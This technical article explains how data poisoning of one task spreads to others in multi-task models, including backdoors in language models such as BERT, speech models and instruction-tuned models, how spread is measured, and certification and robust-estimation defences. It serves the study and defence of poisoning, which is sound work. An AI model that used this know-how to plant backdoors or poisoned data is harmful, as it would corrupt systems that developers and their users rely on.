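# How Poisoned Training Data Spreads Between Tasks in Multi-Task Models

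## Multi-task models and poisoned training data

A multi-task model is a machine-learning model that performs several tasks and uses at least some of the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for all of them. Face ID on a phone is an everyday example, because it has to find the face in the picture and also work out whose face it is (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning*). Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. In a multi-task model, an attacker who corrupts the data for one task may also change what the model does on other tasks, even though nobody touched the data for those tasks.

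### Why developers train tasks together

Developers usually train one model on several tasks because some of the tasks have too little data of their own. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (Rokon, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Walmart, whose software has to determine whether an advertised item suits a search query, whether two queries mean much the same thing, whether a query fits a product type, and three similar relations. There were 404,146 training examples for matching queries with ads, but only 13,798 for comparing two product types. Since "hiking boots" means the same thing in all six tasks, what a model learns about the phrase from the large dataset should help with the small one. When the team trained the language model Gemma-2-2b on the product-type pairs alone, it classified 69.82% of the test pairs correctly. Training it on all six tasks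 raised this to 83.89%. A single model is also cheaper for the company to train and run than six.

But joint training made the same model worse at two of the other tasks: accuracy fell from 86.71% to 81.96% on queries and ads, and from 72.15% to 62.91% on queries and product types. This is negative transfer, in which a task does worse when trained with others than when trained alone. It happened here without an attacker, so poor performance on a clean task (one whose own training data nobody corrupted) in a joint model does not by itself show that poison affected it. The fair comparison is with the same joint model trained entirely on clean data.

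*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) explains negative transfer by treating the shared part of the model as a channel of limited capacity. It proves that the predictive information one shared representation can supply, summed over the tasks, is at most that capacity plus the redundancy among the tasks' labels. Tasks with a lot in common can reuse the same bits, while weakly related tasks compete for them. A poisoned task could presumably hurt the other tasks by filling capacity with useless information, though the theorem is not about attacks.

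*Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two common uses of the word "task". Tasks may be different problems, such as detecting various attributes of a face, or they may correspond to different people, each with a small photo library and a personal version of the same problem.

### How tasks share parameters

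The most common design is a shared encoder with one head per task. The encoder is a network $g$ that turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, its features. A head is a small network, often a single layer, that turns the features into one task's output. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, write the output for task $t$ as

$$f_t\big(g(x;\theta_{sh});\,\theta_t\big)$$

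where $\theta_{sh}$ stands for the encoder's parameters and $\theta_t$ for those of the head. The features are the shared representation, and every head has only these to work from. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces this design, known as hard parameter sharing, to work by Caruana in 1993. It also cites a reason why the design helps: with $N$ tasks, the risk that the shared parameters merely fit quirks of the training examples is smaller, by a factor of order $N$, than the same risk for the heads. How much of the network to leave private is a matter of choice. On an encoder with 1,024 features, Rokon and colleagues' six one-layer heads came to about 18,000 parameters in total, whereas giving each task two private layers as well added about 24 million.

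In soft parameter sharing, every task keeps its own full set of weights and a penalty discourages the sets from drifting apart. *Soft Layer-Specific Multi-Task Summarization with Entailment and Question Generation* (2018) ties a summarization network to networks for two auxiliary tasks in this way, by adding to the loss a multiple of the distance between their corresponding weights. For linear models, Kim (2026), in *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds*, discusses an earlier method by Duan and Wang that minimizes

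$$\sum_j \Big( f_j(\theta_j) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta_j - \beta \rVert_2 \Big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ holds the weights of task $j$, $f_j$ is that task's own loss, and $\beta$ is a common centre that the method estimates along with everything else. With $\lambda = 0$ each task learns alone. With $\lambda$ large enough every $\theta_j$ equals $\beta$, which amounts to pooling all the data, and pooling, Kim notes, is sensitive to tasks that are unlike the rest. (Networks can also exchange features instead of weights. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) describes designs that mix the activations of the separate networks at every layer, at the cost of a total size that grows roughly in line with the number of tasks.)

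Tasks can share an encoder even if they are trained at different times. A developer can add a new head to an encoder that somebody else trained, then train little more than the head. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, call the original model the teacher and the new one the student, and observe that ordinary retraining leaves the student's feature extractor close to the teacher's. Influence then runs in one direction, from the early data to the later tasks.

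*One Model, Many Skills* (2026), which deals with the analysis of program code, uses a mixed arrangement. It keeps the weights of a pretrained encoder fixed and trains small added blocks jointly on several tasks, along with a separate head for each task. The fixed encoder does not isolate the tasks from one another, because they share the added blocks and every task's data shapes them.

A language model may have no separate heads. In one version of the Walmart system, the input opens with a phrase such as "Task Query and Product Title Relevance:", and a single output layer serves all six tasks, so the model can identify the task only from the wording of the input. When Rokon and colleagues removed the phrase and gave each task its own one-layer head, Gemma's overall accuracy dropped from 87.14% to 55.59%. They say unstable training may explain part of the drop, but two private layers per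 task, under the same training settings, brought accuracy back to 88.04%. Instruction tuning extends the use of prompts to specify tasks. Developers fine-tune a language model on instruction and response pairs from many tasks, all of which share every parameter.

### The joint loss and the route it leaves for poison

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are on the training data. Sener and Koltun write the quantity that multi-task training minimizes as a weighted sum of the losses of the $T$ tasks:

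$$\min_{\theta_{sh},\,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\, L_t(\theta_{sh},\theta_t)$$

The weights $c_t$ say how much each task counts. Training lowers the sum in small steps of size $\eta$, each time moving the parameters against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \theta_t - \eta\, c_t \nabla_{\theta_t} L_t \qquad\qquad \theta_{sh} \leftarrow \theta_{sh} - \eta \sum_{t} c_t \nabla_{\theta_{sh}} L_t$$

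Training updates each task's head using only that task's gradient. It updates the shared parameters using a weighted sum of all the tasks' gradients, as *Leveraging convergence behavior to balance conflicting tasks in multi-task learning* (2022) also describes.

Only the shared parameters can therefore carry poison from one task to another. *Multi-Task Learning with Multi-Task Optimization* (2024) notes in passing that a task's own parameters have no influence on the other tasks' losses. If an attacker corrupts task A's data, the corrupted examples change $L_A$, which changes both A's head and the encoder. Task B doesn't use A's head, but it does use the encoder, so B's features change and B's head continues training on the changed features. A's head still matters indirectly, because the gradient from task A passes through it to reach the encoder. Under soft sharing, the poison spreads through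 the penalty. Bad data shift $\theta_A$, which shifts the centre $\beta$, which in turn shifts $\theta_B$. A model steered by a prompt has no task-specific parameters, so any parameter that training changes could carry the poison.

The encoder can carry the effects of poisoned data to task B, but those effects may be small. The encoder's update also includes task B's own gradient, which counteracts the change if the corrupted examples make the features worse for B. The net effect depends partly on how the tasks' gradients are weighted in the sum.

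Rokon and colleagues weight each task by its share of the training examples, so every example counts equally regardless of its task. An attacker who alters 4,000 examples controls about 0.3% of the whole training set, whichever task they belong to. But 4,000 examples make up about 1% of the data for queries and ads, and 29% of the data for pairs of product types. A poison budget, the number or share of training examples that the attacker controls, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured against one task's data or the whole training set.

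### What poisoning aims at and what it alters

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies poisoning attacks largely by the attacker's goal. An availability attack lowers accuracy broadly until the model is not worth using. A targeted attack causes a chosen error on a few chosen inputs without affecting general performance. A backdoor attack trains the model to misbehave only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Rezaei and Liu give the example of a face-recognition system whose training data include pictures of John in a special hat. The system then identifies anyone wearing the hat as John.

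NIST says that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches availability attacks. When a model has many tasks, this is true only if someone monitors each task. The smallest of the Walmart tasks accounts for 4,600 of 453,511 test examples, so the model could fail on it completely and lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

The simplest way to poison training data is to attach wrong labels to examples, although NIST warns that lowering a model's general accuracy this way may take a large percentage of poisoned samples. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the inputs and cannot choose the labels, as is the case in many real situations. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus software or some other outside process labels it. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with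 false labels, but they are harder to spot by checking labels because the labels are correct.

The attacker's aim also affects how much training on the clean tasks counteracts the poison. When poison makes the features generally worse, the clean tasks' losses rise and their gradients counteract the damage. A backdoor's trigger does not occur in the clean tasks' training data, so their losses are the same whether or not the encoder has learned to detect it, and their gradients do not counteract it. If the trigger later appears in an input to task B, the task's head may respond strongly or not at all. The response depends more or less by chance on the head's weights, and the equations alone do not determine it.

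### Direct, indirect and hybrid attacks

A film site might treat each user as a task, fitting a separate model of taste for each account and linking the models so that people with few ratings benefit from the ratings of others. An attacker might want the site to recommend a certain film to a certain group of real users.

In a direct attack, the attacker breaks into the targeted users' accounts and enters false ratings there, so the corrupted tasks are the same ones the attacker wants to change. In an indirect attack, the attacker opens fake accounts and rates films from them. The real users' ratings stay unchanged, so the attack can affect their recommendations only through the connections between the models. A hybrid attack does both. The indirect attack is by far the easiest for most attackers, since anybody can open an account.

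*Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2020) defines the same three attacks for mobile phones that train linked models without sharing their data. Let $N_{tar}$ be the set of phones whose performance the attacker wants to harm, and $N_{sou}$ the set into which the attacker puts corrupted data. The attack is direct if $N_{tar} = N_{sou}$ and indirect if the two sets have no members in common. A hybrid attack puts corrupted data into both target phones and other phones. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2018) had already distinguished direct from indirect poisoning.

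All of these terms describe what the attacker intends. Poison can also cause spillover, which is misbehaviour on a task that the attacker did not aim at. For example, if false ratings in ten stolen accounts also change the recommendations in an eleventh, the change in the eleventh is spillover. Whether the harm was intended makes little difference to the victim, but it matters when interpreting the evidence, because an attacker who optimizes the poison to reach task B will probably reach it more often than one who did not consider B.

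### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Multi-task models are vulnerable to poisoning" can be a claim about any of three things.

*Can an attacker poison a given task?* The attacker corrupts the training data for task A, and the researcher tests the model on task A. A successful attack is not very surprising, since single-task models can be poisoned too, and it is not evidence that poisoning spreads between tasks, however many other tasks the model has.

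*Does poison in one task harm another?* Here the attacker corrupts the data for one task, and the researcher tests the model on a different one. Rezaei and Liu imagined a developer who wants to detect facial expressions but has too little data, and so adds face recognition as an auxiliary task, using a public dataset that an attacker has poisoned. They left open whether the attack would work, and wrote that nobody had yet studied the security of multi-task learning, although Zhao and colleagues already had. There may be no general answer. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of language models that take speech as input, found that a backdoor's spread depended on both the component and the task.

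The question of whether a backdoor survives when somebody reuses a model can arise without a second task, for example when a company retrains a face-recognition model on its own staff and keeps using it for face recognition. NIST describes latent backdoors, which attackers design to survive retraining of a network's last few layers on clean data.

In model merging, it is hard to separate whether a backdoor harms other tasks from whether it survives merging. Developers fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on different tasks, then add a weighted combination of the resulting weight changes to the original. The tasks share no joint loss and are combined only in this final sum. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) considers an attacker who controls the data of one task and targets another. It splits the attacker's weight change into an honest part and a backdoor part, $\Delta\theta_j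 = \Delta\theta_{c_j} + \Delta\theta_b$. Both parts enter the merged model, but the backdoor may no longer work there. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) presents its method as the first with which even the simplest classical backdoors withstand merging, which suggests that merging had often disabled them before. If an attack on another task fails, the failure alone therefore does not show whether merging disabled the backdoor or left it working on the attacker's own task but not on the target task.

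## How spread from one task to another is measured

The simplest way to test whether poison in task A has hurt task B is to check whether B's accuracy on clean inputs has dropped. This requires a second model for comparison, and the result depends on which model is used.

### Accuracy on each task

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model on tasks A and B together. An attacker then corrupts the training data for A, and the developer trains the same model again without noticing. The developer also has a model trained only on B.

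| Invented figures, % correct | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on B alone | – | 82 |
| Trained jointly, all data clean | 90 | 85 |
| Trained jointly, A's data poisoned | 60 | 79 |

The damage to B is the difference between the two joint models:

$$\text{loss}_B = \text{Acc}_B(f_{clean}) - \text{Acc}_B(f_{poisoned}) = 85 - 79 = 6 \text{ points}$$

Someone who compared only with the single-task model would report 3 points of damage, half the real amount. Where there is negative transfer, as at Walmart, the same comparison overstates the damage.

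The single-task model is still worth training because it shows whether sharing helps task B. Compared with that model, sharing raised B's score by 3 points before the attack and lowered it by 3 points afterwards. Half of the 6-point drop is therefore the lost benefit of training with task A, which would also have disappeared if the developer had deleted A. The other half is harm caused by sharing, since it leaves B with a lower score than if it had been trained alone.

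Some tasks are measured by error rather than accuracy. For a model that guesses speakers' ages, the usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which it is wrong. For transcription it is the word error rate, which divides the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words by the number of words in the correct transcript. Lower is better for both, so the subtraction is reversed. A two-year increase in error can't be meaningfully added to a two-point drop in accuracy, which is one reason to report each task separately.

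Clean accuracy reveals general damage to the shared features but hardly reveals backdoors, because clean inputs do not contain the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors in simple single-task classifiers of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The backdoors worked on at least 96.67% of triggered inputs in every condition, while clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points on the digits and fell by at most 3.3 on the clothing.

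### Attack success rate

To detect a backdoor, the tester has to put the trigger into the test inputs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, compute the attack success rate as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f'(x_i') = y_t\big]$$

where $f'$ is the poisoned model, $x_i'$ is a test input with the trigger added, $y_t$ is the output the attacker wants, and the bracket counts 1 when the two match.

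The figure depends on which inputs are counted. *BITE* (2022), on backdoors in text classifiers, leaves out inputs whose true label is already the target, since the model would give that answer anyway. Zhang and colleagues add the trigger to every test input and count them all. If half of a set of film reviews are negative and the attacker's target is "negative", a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger scores 50% by their formula. They report 50.03% in a setting that gave the backdoor little weight in training and 50.27% in one with relatively few poisoned examples, so the backdoor probably failed completely in both.

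A larger problem is that a trigger may work on a model nobody has poisoned. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained pairs of text classifiers, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, and gave both the same triggered test set $T$. They propose reporting the difference:

$$\big|\,\text{success}(f_{poisoned}, T) - \text{success}(f_{clean}, T)\,\big|$$

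When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the language model BERT, poisoned on a sentiment dataset, gave the attacker's answer 98.18% of the time. Clean BERT did so 25.46% of the time, so the poison accounts for about 73 points. When the trigger was a poetic style and the task was to detect hate speech, the figures were 90.04% and 88.55%. Nearly all of that "attack" would have happened without any poison. Shen and colleagues give two reasons: rewriting a sentence as poetry can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and it can change the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes the correct one. A single inserted word does neither so easily, and with that kind of trigger clean BERT went wrong only about 8 or 9% of the time. (The absolute value in the formula is a mistake, arguably. If poisoning made a trigger less effective than before, the formula would count the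 decline as attack strength.)

Some image triggers also work on clean models. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) uses triggers that push a picture towards the target label even without poisoning. They worked on clean classifiers between 41% and 76% of the time, compared with 82% to 97% for poisoned ones. In merged multi-task models, *Backdoor Vectors* found that triggers which exploit a weakness already present in a clean model still worked when the attacker had contributed no poisoned model. Without a clean model for comparison, a researcher who saw such a trigger succeed on task B would conclude that the poison had spread from task A.

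A related control is to test the poisoned model with the wrong trigger. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) argues that the success rate for a wrong trigger should be zero. If the rate is high, the model is reacting to any odd input.

Spread is also hard to measure because the attacker's output may have no meaning on the other task. Suppose poisoned data trains a speech model to label the speaker "angry" whenever a recording contains a click. "Angry" is not a possible answer when the task is to guess the speaker's age, so the attack success rate on age is undefined unless someone chooses a target age. Even with a target, the measure can be too strict. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* counts an attack on transcription as a success only if the model produces the planted sentence exactly. If the model transcribes a triggered recording as gibberish, the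 attack counts as a failure, even though the transcript is useless to the user.

The measured spread also depends on the head used to test the encoder. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tested poisoned image encoders in two ways, by matching image features to descriptions of the classes and by training a single layer on top of the features. Sometimes the backdoor worked with direct matching but not with the trained layer. An encoder may therefore still be poisoned even if the attack fails through one head.

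### Counting planted content

Language models write free text, and there the attacker may want a particular word to appear. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, a benchmark for poisoned instruction tuning, search for such words on the tasks the attacker did not aim at. Their spillover rate is

$$\frac{1}{|D_{other}|}\sum_{x \in D_{other}} \mathbf{1}\big[f'(x) \text{ contains a word from } E\big]$$

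where $D_{other}$ is a set of prompts from the other tasks and $E$ is the attacker's list, which may hold one word or a whole category such as the countries of Central America. No trigger is involved, since the poison ties the word to a task.

This count is easy to compute, and easy to interpret when it is positive, but it detects only the terms on the list. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a search for "Guatemala" does not match "Guatemalan". More seriously, the count misses diffuse damage. If the poison makes a model translate badly or get its sums wrong without ever mentioning Guatemala, the spillover rate is zero.

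Measuring spread also requires a baseline, because a model can mention a year or an animal for reasons unrelated to the poison. Sun and colleagues checked their models before fine-tuning, found no planted words in the answers on the other tasks, and attributed all later spillover to the poison. A stricter control would be to fine-tune the same models on the same 1,000 clean examples without the ten poisoned ones, because ordinary fine-tuning can also change which words a model uses.

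### Divergence between output distributions

Zhang and colleagues, who studied what happens when somebody reuses a backdoored language model for an unrelated task, needed a measure that works without a target. They first compute the share of test inputs that receive each label, once with the trigger ($P$) and once without it ($Q$). The Kullback-Leibler divergence then measures how far apart the two sets of shares are:

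$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{j} P_j \log\frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

It is zero if the shares are identical. In one of their experiments the new task was to decide whether a tweet is about a real disaster. Without the trigger the model split the tweets evenly, (0.500, 0.500), and with the trigger it put nearly all of them in one class, (0.988, 0.012):

$$0.988\,\log\frac{0.988}{0.500} + 0.012\,\log\frac{0.012}{0.500} \approx 0.673 - 0.045 = 0.628$$

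With natural logarithms, the most that an even two-way split can give is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so this backdoor had almost the largest effect the measure can record. On other tasks the ceiling is different. If the trigger sends every input to a label that normally receives a share $q$ of them, the divergence is $\log(1/q)$. That is 1.6 for a label with a 20% share and 3.9 for one with a 2% share, although the model ignores its input equally in both cases. A divergence of 0.6 could therefore mean a total collapse on one task and a modest shift on another. (If a label never appears without the trigger and does appear with it, the formula divides by zero.)

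The divergence captures diffuse changes that a word count misses, but it also captures harmless ones. One of the triggers was the word "Trump", which replaced the first word of each text. A competent topic classifier should be somewhat more likely to predict "politics" when a text contains that word, and the divergence rises whether or not the new prediction is right. Zhang and colleagues compare triggered and untriggered inputs to the same poisoned model, so their figures include any ordinary effect of the word. The word alone seems very unlikely to move a split from 50–50 to 99–1, but it could plausibly produce divergences of a few hundredths. Running the same comparison on an unpoisoned model would show whether it does.

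The divergence also cannot detect harm when changes in opposite directions cancel, because it uses only the totals for each label. For example, a model might correctly classify 100 tweets, 50 about disasters and 50 not. If the trigger flips every answer, the model gets all 100 wrong but still puts 50 tweets in each class, so the divergence is zero. Accuracy on the triggered inputs would reveal this harm, as would a count of how many individual answers changed.

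### Similarity between features

All the measures so far look at outputs. Cosine similarity looks at the shared representation, where the effect on other tasks has to begin. For an input $x$, its triggered copy $x'$ and an encoder $g$, it is

$$\cos\big(g(x), g(x')\big) = \frac{g(x)\cdot g(x')}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x')\rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two lists of features point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* averages this over 100 pairs of recordings, one with the sound of a typewriter and one without. In an unpoisoned speech model, the pairs were almost perfectly aligned, which rules out the sound alone as the cause of any large change in the features.

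The similarity does not measure whether later parts of the model use the change. The researchers took encoders from poisoned models and trained the remaining parts on clean data. For the transcription backdoor, the similarity was only 0.62 straight after the encoder, yet the attack on the finished model never succeeded. The emotion backdoor still succeeded 63.5% of the time, even though the similarity had recovered to 0.93 after the connector, a small network between the encoder and the language model.

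Geometry helps explain this. Two feature lists of equal length with a similarity of 0.93 still differ by about 37% of that length. The direction of the shift also matters. If a one-layer head computes a score as $w \cdot g(x)$, the trigger changes the score by $w \cdot (g(x') - g(x))$. However large the shift, only the part along $w$ affects the score, and even a small shift in that direction can change the answer. The same shift can therefore be harmless for task A but cause serious errors in task B.

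### Chance and averages

Two training runs on identical data can give noticeably different models. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, the speech model with the emotion backdoor scored 64.2% on recognizing emotions in clean recordings, while the clean model scored 61.2%. The poison is unlikely to have caused this 3-point improvement, which may be due to chance. The 3 points that task B gained from sharing in the example above could also be due to chance.

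The remedy is to train several clean and several poisoned models with different random seeds. Suppose B's accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points (another invented figure). With one clean run and one poisoned run, the standard error of the difference is $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$ points, and a measured loss of 6 points is only about twice that. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the loss.

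Attack success can vary even more than accuracy. Sun and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark with three random selections of data, and in one configuration the success rate was 63.7% with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Sampling several answers from one trained model does not reveal this variation, since they all come from the same training run. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* trained 32 models for every configuration, because each model could hold only one backdoor, and this took roughly 10,000 GPU hours. The computing time needed probably explains why so many experiments rely on a single run.

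Like overall accuracy, an average over tasks can hide one badly affected task. Sun and colleagues test spillover on ten prompts from each of 50 tasks, so a task on which every answer contained the planted word would raise the overall rate by only 2 percentage points. They report a mean of 0.47% over all models and configurations, but the rate reached 6.6% in one configuration. The worst task's rate is therefore worth reporting alongside the average, but it also needs careful interpretation, because with only ten prompts per task, one answer that contains the word by chance gives a task a rate of 10%.

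### Testing against attacks and proving a guarantee

Every measure above is empirical, based on running one or a few particular attacks and recording the results. If task B is unharmed, it has withstood only those attacks, and an attacker who knows about the test can look for others. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, make this objection to defences that target specific attack strategies, because such defences may not work against new or more sophisticated attacks.

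Certified robustness means there is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given result. A method for producing such proofs is sound if every result it marks as safe is safe, and complete if it marks every safe result as safe. Sosnin and colleagues use "certification" only for methods that are sound but incomplete, so a model that such a method fails to certify may still be safe.

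One approach is to train many models and let them vote. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, build on an existing method that splits the training data into separate portions and trains one model on each. A changed example can affect only the model that trained on its portion. The worst it can do is move one vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are their vote counts, then $k$ changed examples cannot alter the result as long as

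$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

With 70 votes against 20, the gap is 50, so no set of 24 changes can alter the answer. Ghitu and Wicker extend this to generated text, where changing one word affects every word after it, and to proofs that a model will not produce a specific harmful phrase. They certify an agent's use of tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the data. They also tested practical backdoor attacks on the voting models and found that the success rate fell from 40–48% to below 6%. They measured this drop only for the attacks they ran, whereas the certificate covers every attack within the budget of changes.

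No published certificate seems to address spread between tasks specifically. If a developer pooled the data of all tasks before splitting it, a voting certificate for an answer on task B would also hold against poison in task A, because the budget $k$ counts changed examples from every task. But the proof assumes that one bad example can make a model vote for any answer. It treats a bad example from a remote task as being as dangerous as one from task B, so it cannot show that B is safer from A's poison than from its own. Splitting also leaves each model with little data for small tasks. For example, if Walmart's 13,798 pairs of product types were divided among 100 models, each would get about 138.

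*Abstract Gradient Training* might be a more direct method. It follows training step by step and computes a region that contains every set of parameters the model could end up with, given the changes the attacker may make. If the attacker can change only task A's data in a multi-task model, the method would in principle bound the encoder and task B's head, and hence B's answers, which would certify a limit on the spread. The bounds might well be too loose to be useful, since the region has to cover the worst case at every step and B's head trains on features that are themselves uncertain.

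## Mathematical results on learning when some tasks are corrupted

For linear models, statisticians have proved limits on how much corrupted tasks can harm clean ones, whatever the attacker puts into the corrupted data. These proofs rely on a very simple description of a multi-task model.

### A linear encoder with linear heads

Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, consider $T$ tasks with $n$ training examples each. Every input $x$ is a list of $p$ numbers, and in a clean task $t$ the correct output is a weighted sum of them plus random noise:

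$$y = x^\top \beta_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \beta_t = A_t\,\theta_t$$

The matrix $A_t$ has $p$ rows and $r$ perpendicular columns of length one. It is the encoder, because $A_t^\top x$ turns the $p$ inputs into $r$ features, and the $r$ numbers in $\theta_t$ are the head. The clean tasks' encoders may differ slightly. A number $h$ between 0 and 1 measures how far each one is tilted from a common centre, and $h=0$ means that all clean tasks have the same encoder. The attacker may replace the data of a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tasks with anything.

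The harm to a clean task is the distance $\lVert\hat\beta_t-\beta_t\rVert$ between its estimated and true coefficients. Training a task alone requires estimating $p$ numbers from $n$ examples, which leaves an error of order $\sqrt{p/n}$. If the shared encoder were known, only $r$ numbers would need estimating, and the error would fall to about $\sqrt{r/n}$. With $p=80$ and $r=10$, sharing could cut the error to about 35% of its size when the task is trained alone.

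This setting matches an indirect attack because the clean tasks' own data are untouched. If an attacker adds a few bad examples to every task, no clean tasks remain and the bounds provide no guarantee.

### How one task can capture the representation

Suppose that ten tasks with two input features share a one-dimensional representation. Nine clean tasks have coefficients $(1,0)$, and the attacker gives the tenth the coefficients $(0,c)$. Side by side, they form the matrix

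$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&\cdots&1&0\\0&0&\cdots&0&c\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly its columns, taken together, point along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For $B/\sqrt{10}$, they are 0.95 along the clean tasks' direction and $c/3.16$ along the corrupted task's. A one-dimensional representation has to align with the direction that has the larger singular value, so it aligns with the corrupted task's direction once $c$ exceeds 3.

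Ordinary joint training gives the same result. Suppose the input features are uncorrelated and have variance one, and let $\phi$ be the angle between the representation and the clean tasks' direction. Once every head fits as well as it can, the avoidable loss summed over the ten tasks is

$$9\sin^2\phi + c^2\cos^2\phi$$

For $c<3$ the minimum is at $\phi=0$, and all the loss falls on the corrupted task. For $c>3$ the minimum jumps to 90 degrees. The nine clean tasks then get a feature that is useless to them, so their best heads are zero and they lose all their signal. Collecting more data doesn't help, because this calculation doesn't involve noise.

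A poisoned task that is too weak to capture the representation can still rotate it. For example, a poisoned task with coefficients $(2,2)$, a vector of length 2.83, rotates the representation by about 21 degrees and leaves every clean task with a coefficient error of 0.36. A vector of the same length perpendicular to the clean tasks' coefficients would do no harm.

### Keeping more directions

Capture happens in the example because the representation has room for only one direction. Huang, Feng and Ying (2025), in *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination*, propose making room for the corrupted tasks' directions instead of trying to identify the corrupted tasks.

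Their method begins by fitting each task alone and placing the estimated coefficients side by side in a matrix $\hat B$. It then computes the singular values of $\hat B/\sqrt T$ and keeps every direction whose value reaches a threshold $\tau$, however many there are. The threshold sits at about the level that noise could produce by itself. In their simulations it is

$$\tau = 2.5\sqrt{\frac{p+T}{nT}}$$

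Next, the method refits each task within the directions it has kept, which gives a shared estimate $m_t$. Finally it estimates all $p$ coefficients once more, this time with a penalty for moving away from $m_t$. With $f_t$ for the task's own loss, the final estimate is

$$\hat\beta_t=\arg\min_\beta\Big\{f_t(\beta)+\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt n}\,\lVert\beta-m_t\rVert_2\Big\}$$

With 100 examples per task, the threshold in the ten-task example is 0.27. If $c=4$, the singular values are 0.95 and 1.26, so both directions stay, including the one needed for the clean tasks. However, each clean task then has two coefficients to estimate instead of one, just as it would if trained alone, so the attacker has destroyed the benefit of sharing but done no further damage. If $c=0.5$, the corrupted task's singular value is 0.16, below the threshold, and its direction drops out.

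The attacker also can't cancel out a clean direction. The strength of $\hat B$ along a direction $u$ is $\sum_t (u^\top\hat\beta_t)^2$, and no task can contribute a negative term. If the method averaged the tasks' coefficients, a single corrupted task with $(-9,0)$ would exactly cancel the nine clean ones. With the sum of squares, it raises the strength of their direction from 9 to 90.

### Why the last step limits the harm

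The last step penalizes the distance from $m_t$ rather than its square, so the penalty pulls the estimate toward $m_t$ with the same strength, $\gamma/\sqrt n$, at any distance. A squared penalty would pull harder as the distance grew. If a task's own fit is close to $m_t$, the final estimate is exactly $m_t$, and the task gets the full benefit of sharing. If poisoned data has put $m_t$ far from the truth, the estimate moves only a distance of order $\gamma/\sqrt n$ from the task's own fit. Huang and colleagues make $\gamma$ proportional to $\sqrt{p+\log T}$, which keeps this movement to about the size of the single-task error.

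If the earlier steps had failed in the example and kept only the corrupted direction, the shared estimate for each clean task would be about $(0,0)$. With $\gamma = 0.5\sqrt{p+\log T}$ from the simulations, the last step would pull a clean task's estimate from about $(1,0)$ to about $(0.90,0)$. This would add an error of 0.10, compared with an error of 1 without the last step and a typical error of about 0.14 for a task trained alone.

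The last step only limits how far poisoned data can reduce a task's performance below what it would reach if trained alone. It can't restore the lost benefit of sharing, which was 14 percentage points for Walmart's product-type pairs.

The cap also depends on every clean task having enough data to be learned reasonably well on its own. The proof requires $n$ to be at least a constant times $p+\log T$. The tasks with the least data therefore get the least protection, even though they tend to need sharing most.

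### What the error bound depends on

When the clean tasks share exactly the same encoder and have coefficients of similar length, the bound simplifies. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with high probability every clean task satisfies

$$\lVert\hat\beta_t-\beta_t\rVert \;\lesssim\; \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k^*}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{pr}{n(1-\varepsilon)T}},\ \sqrt{\frac pn}\right\}$$

$$k^*=\min\{\,r+r_{out},\ r+\varepsilon T,\ p,\ T\,\}$$

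Here $r_{out}$ is the number of directions that the corrupted tasks' fitted coefficients occupy, so $k^*$ limits how many directions the method keeps. The term with $k^*$ is the error from estimating a task's own head within those directions. The term with $pr$ is the error from learning the shared directions, and only the $n(1-\varepsilon)T$ clean examples help reduce it. The last term, $\sqrt{p/n}$, is the single-task error, which caps the total. If the clean encoders differ, there is an extra term that grows with $h$.

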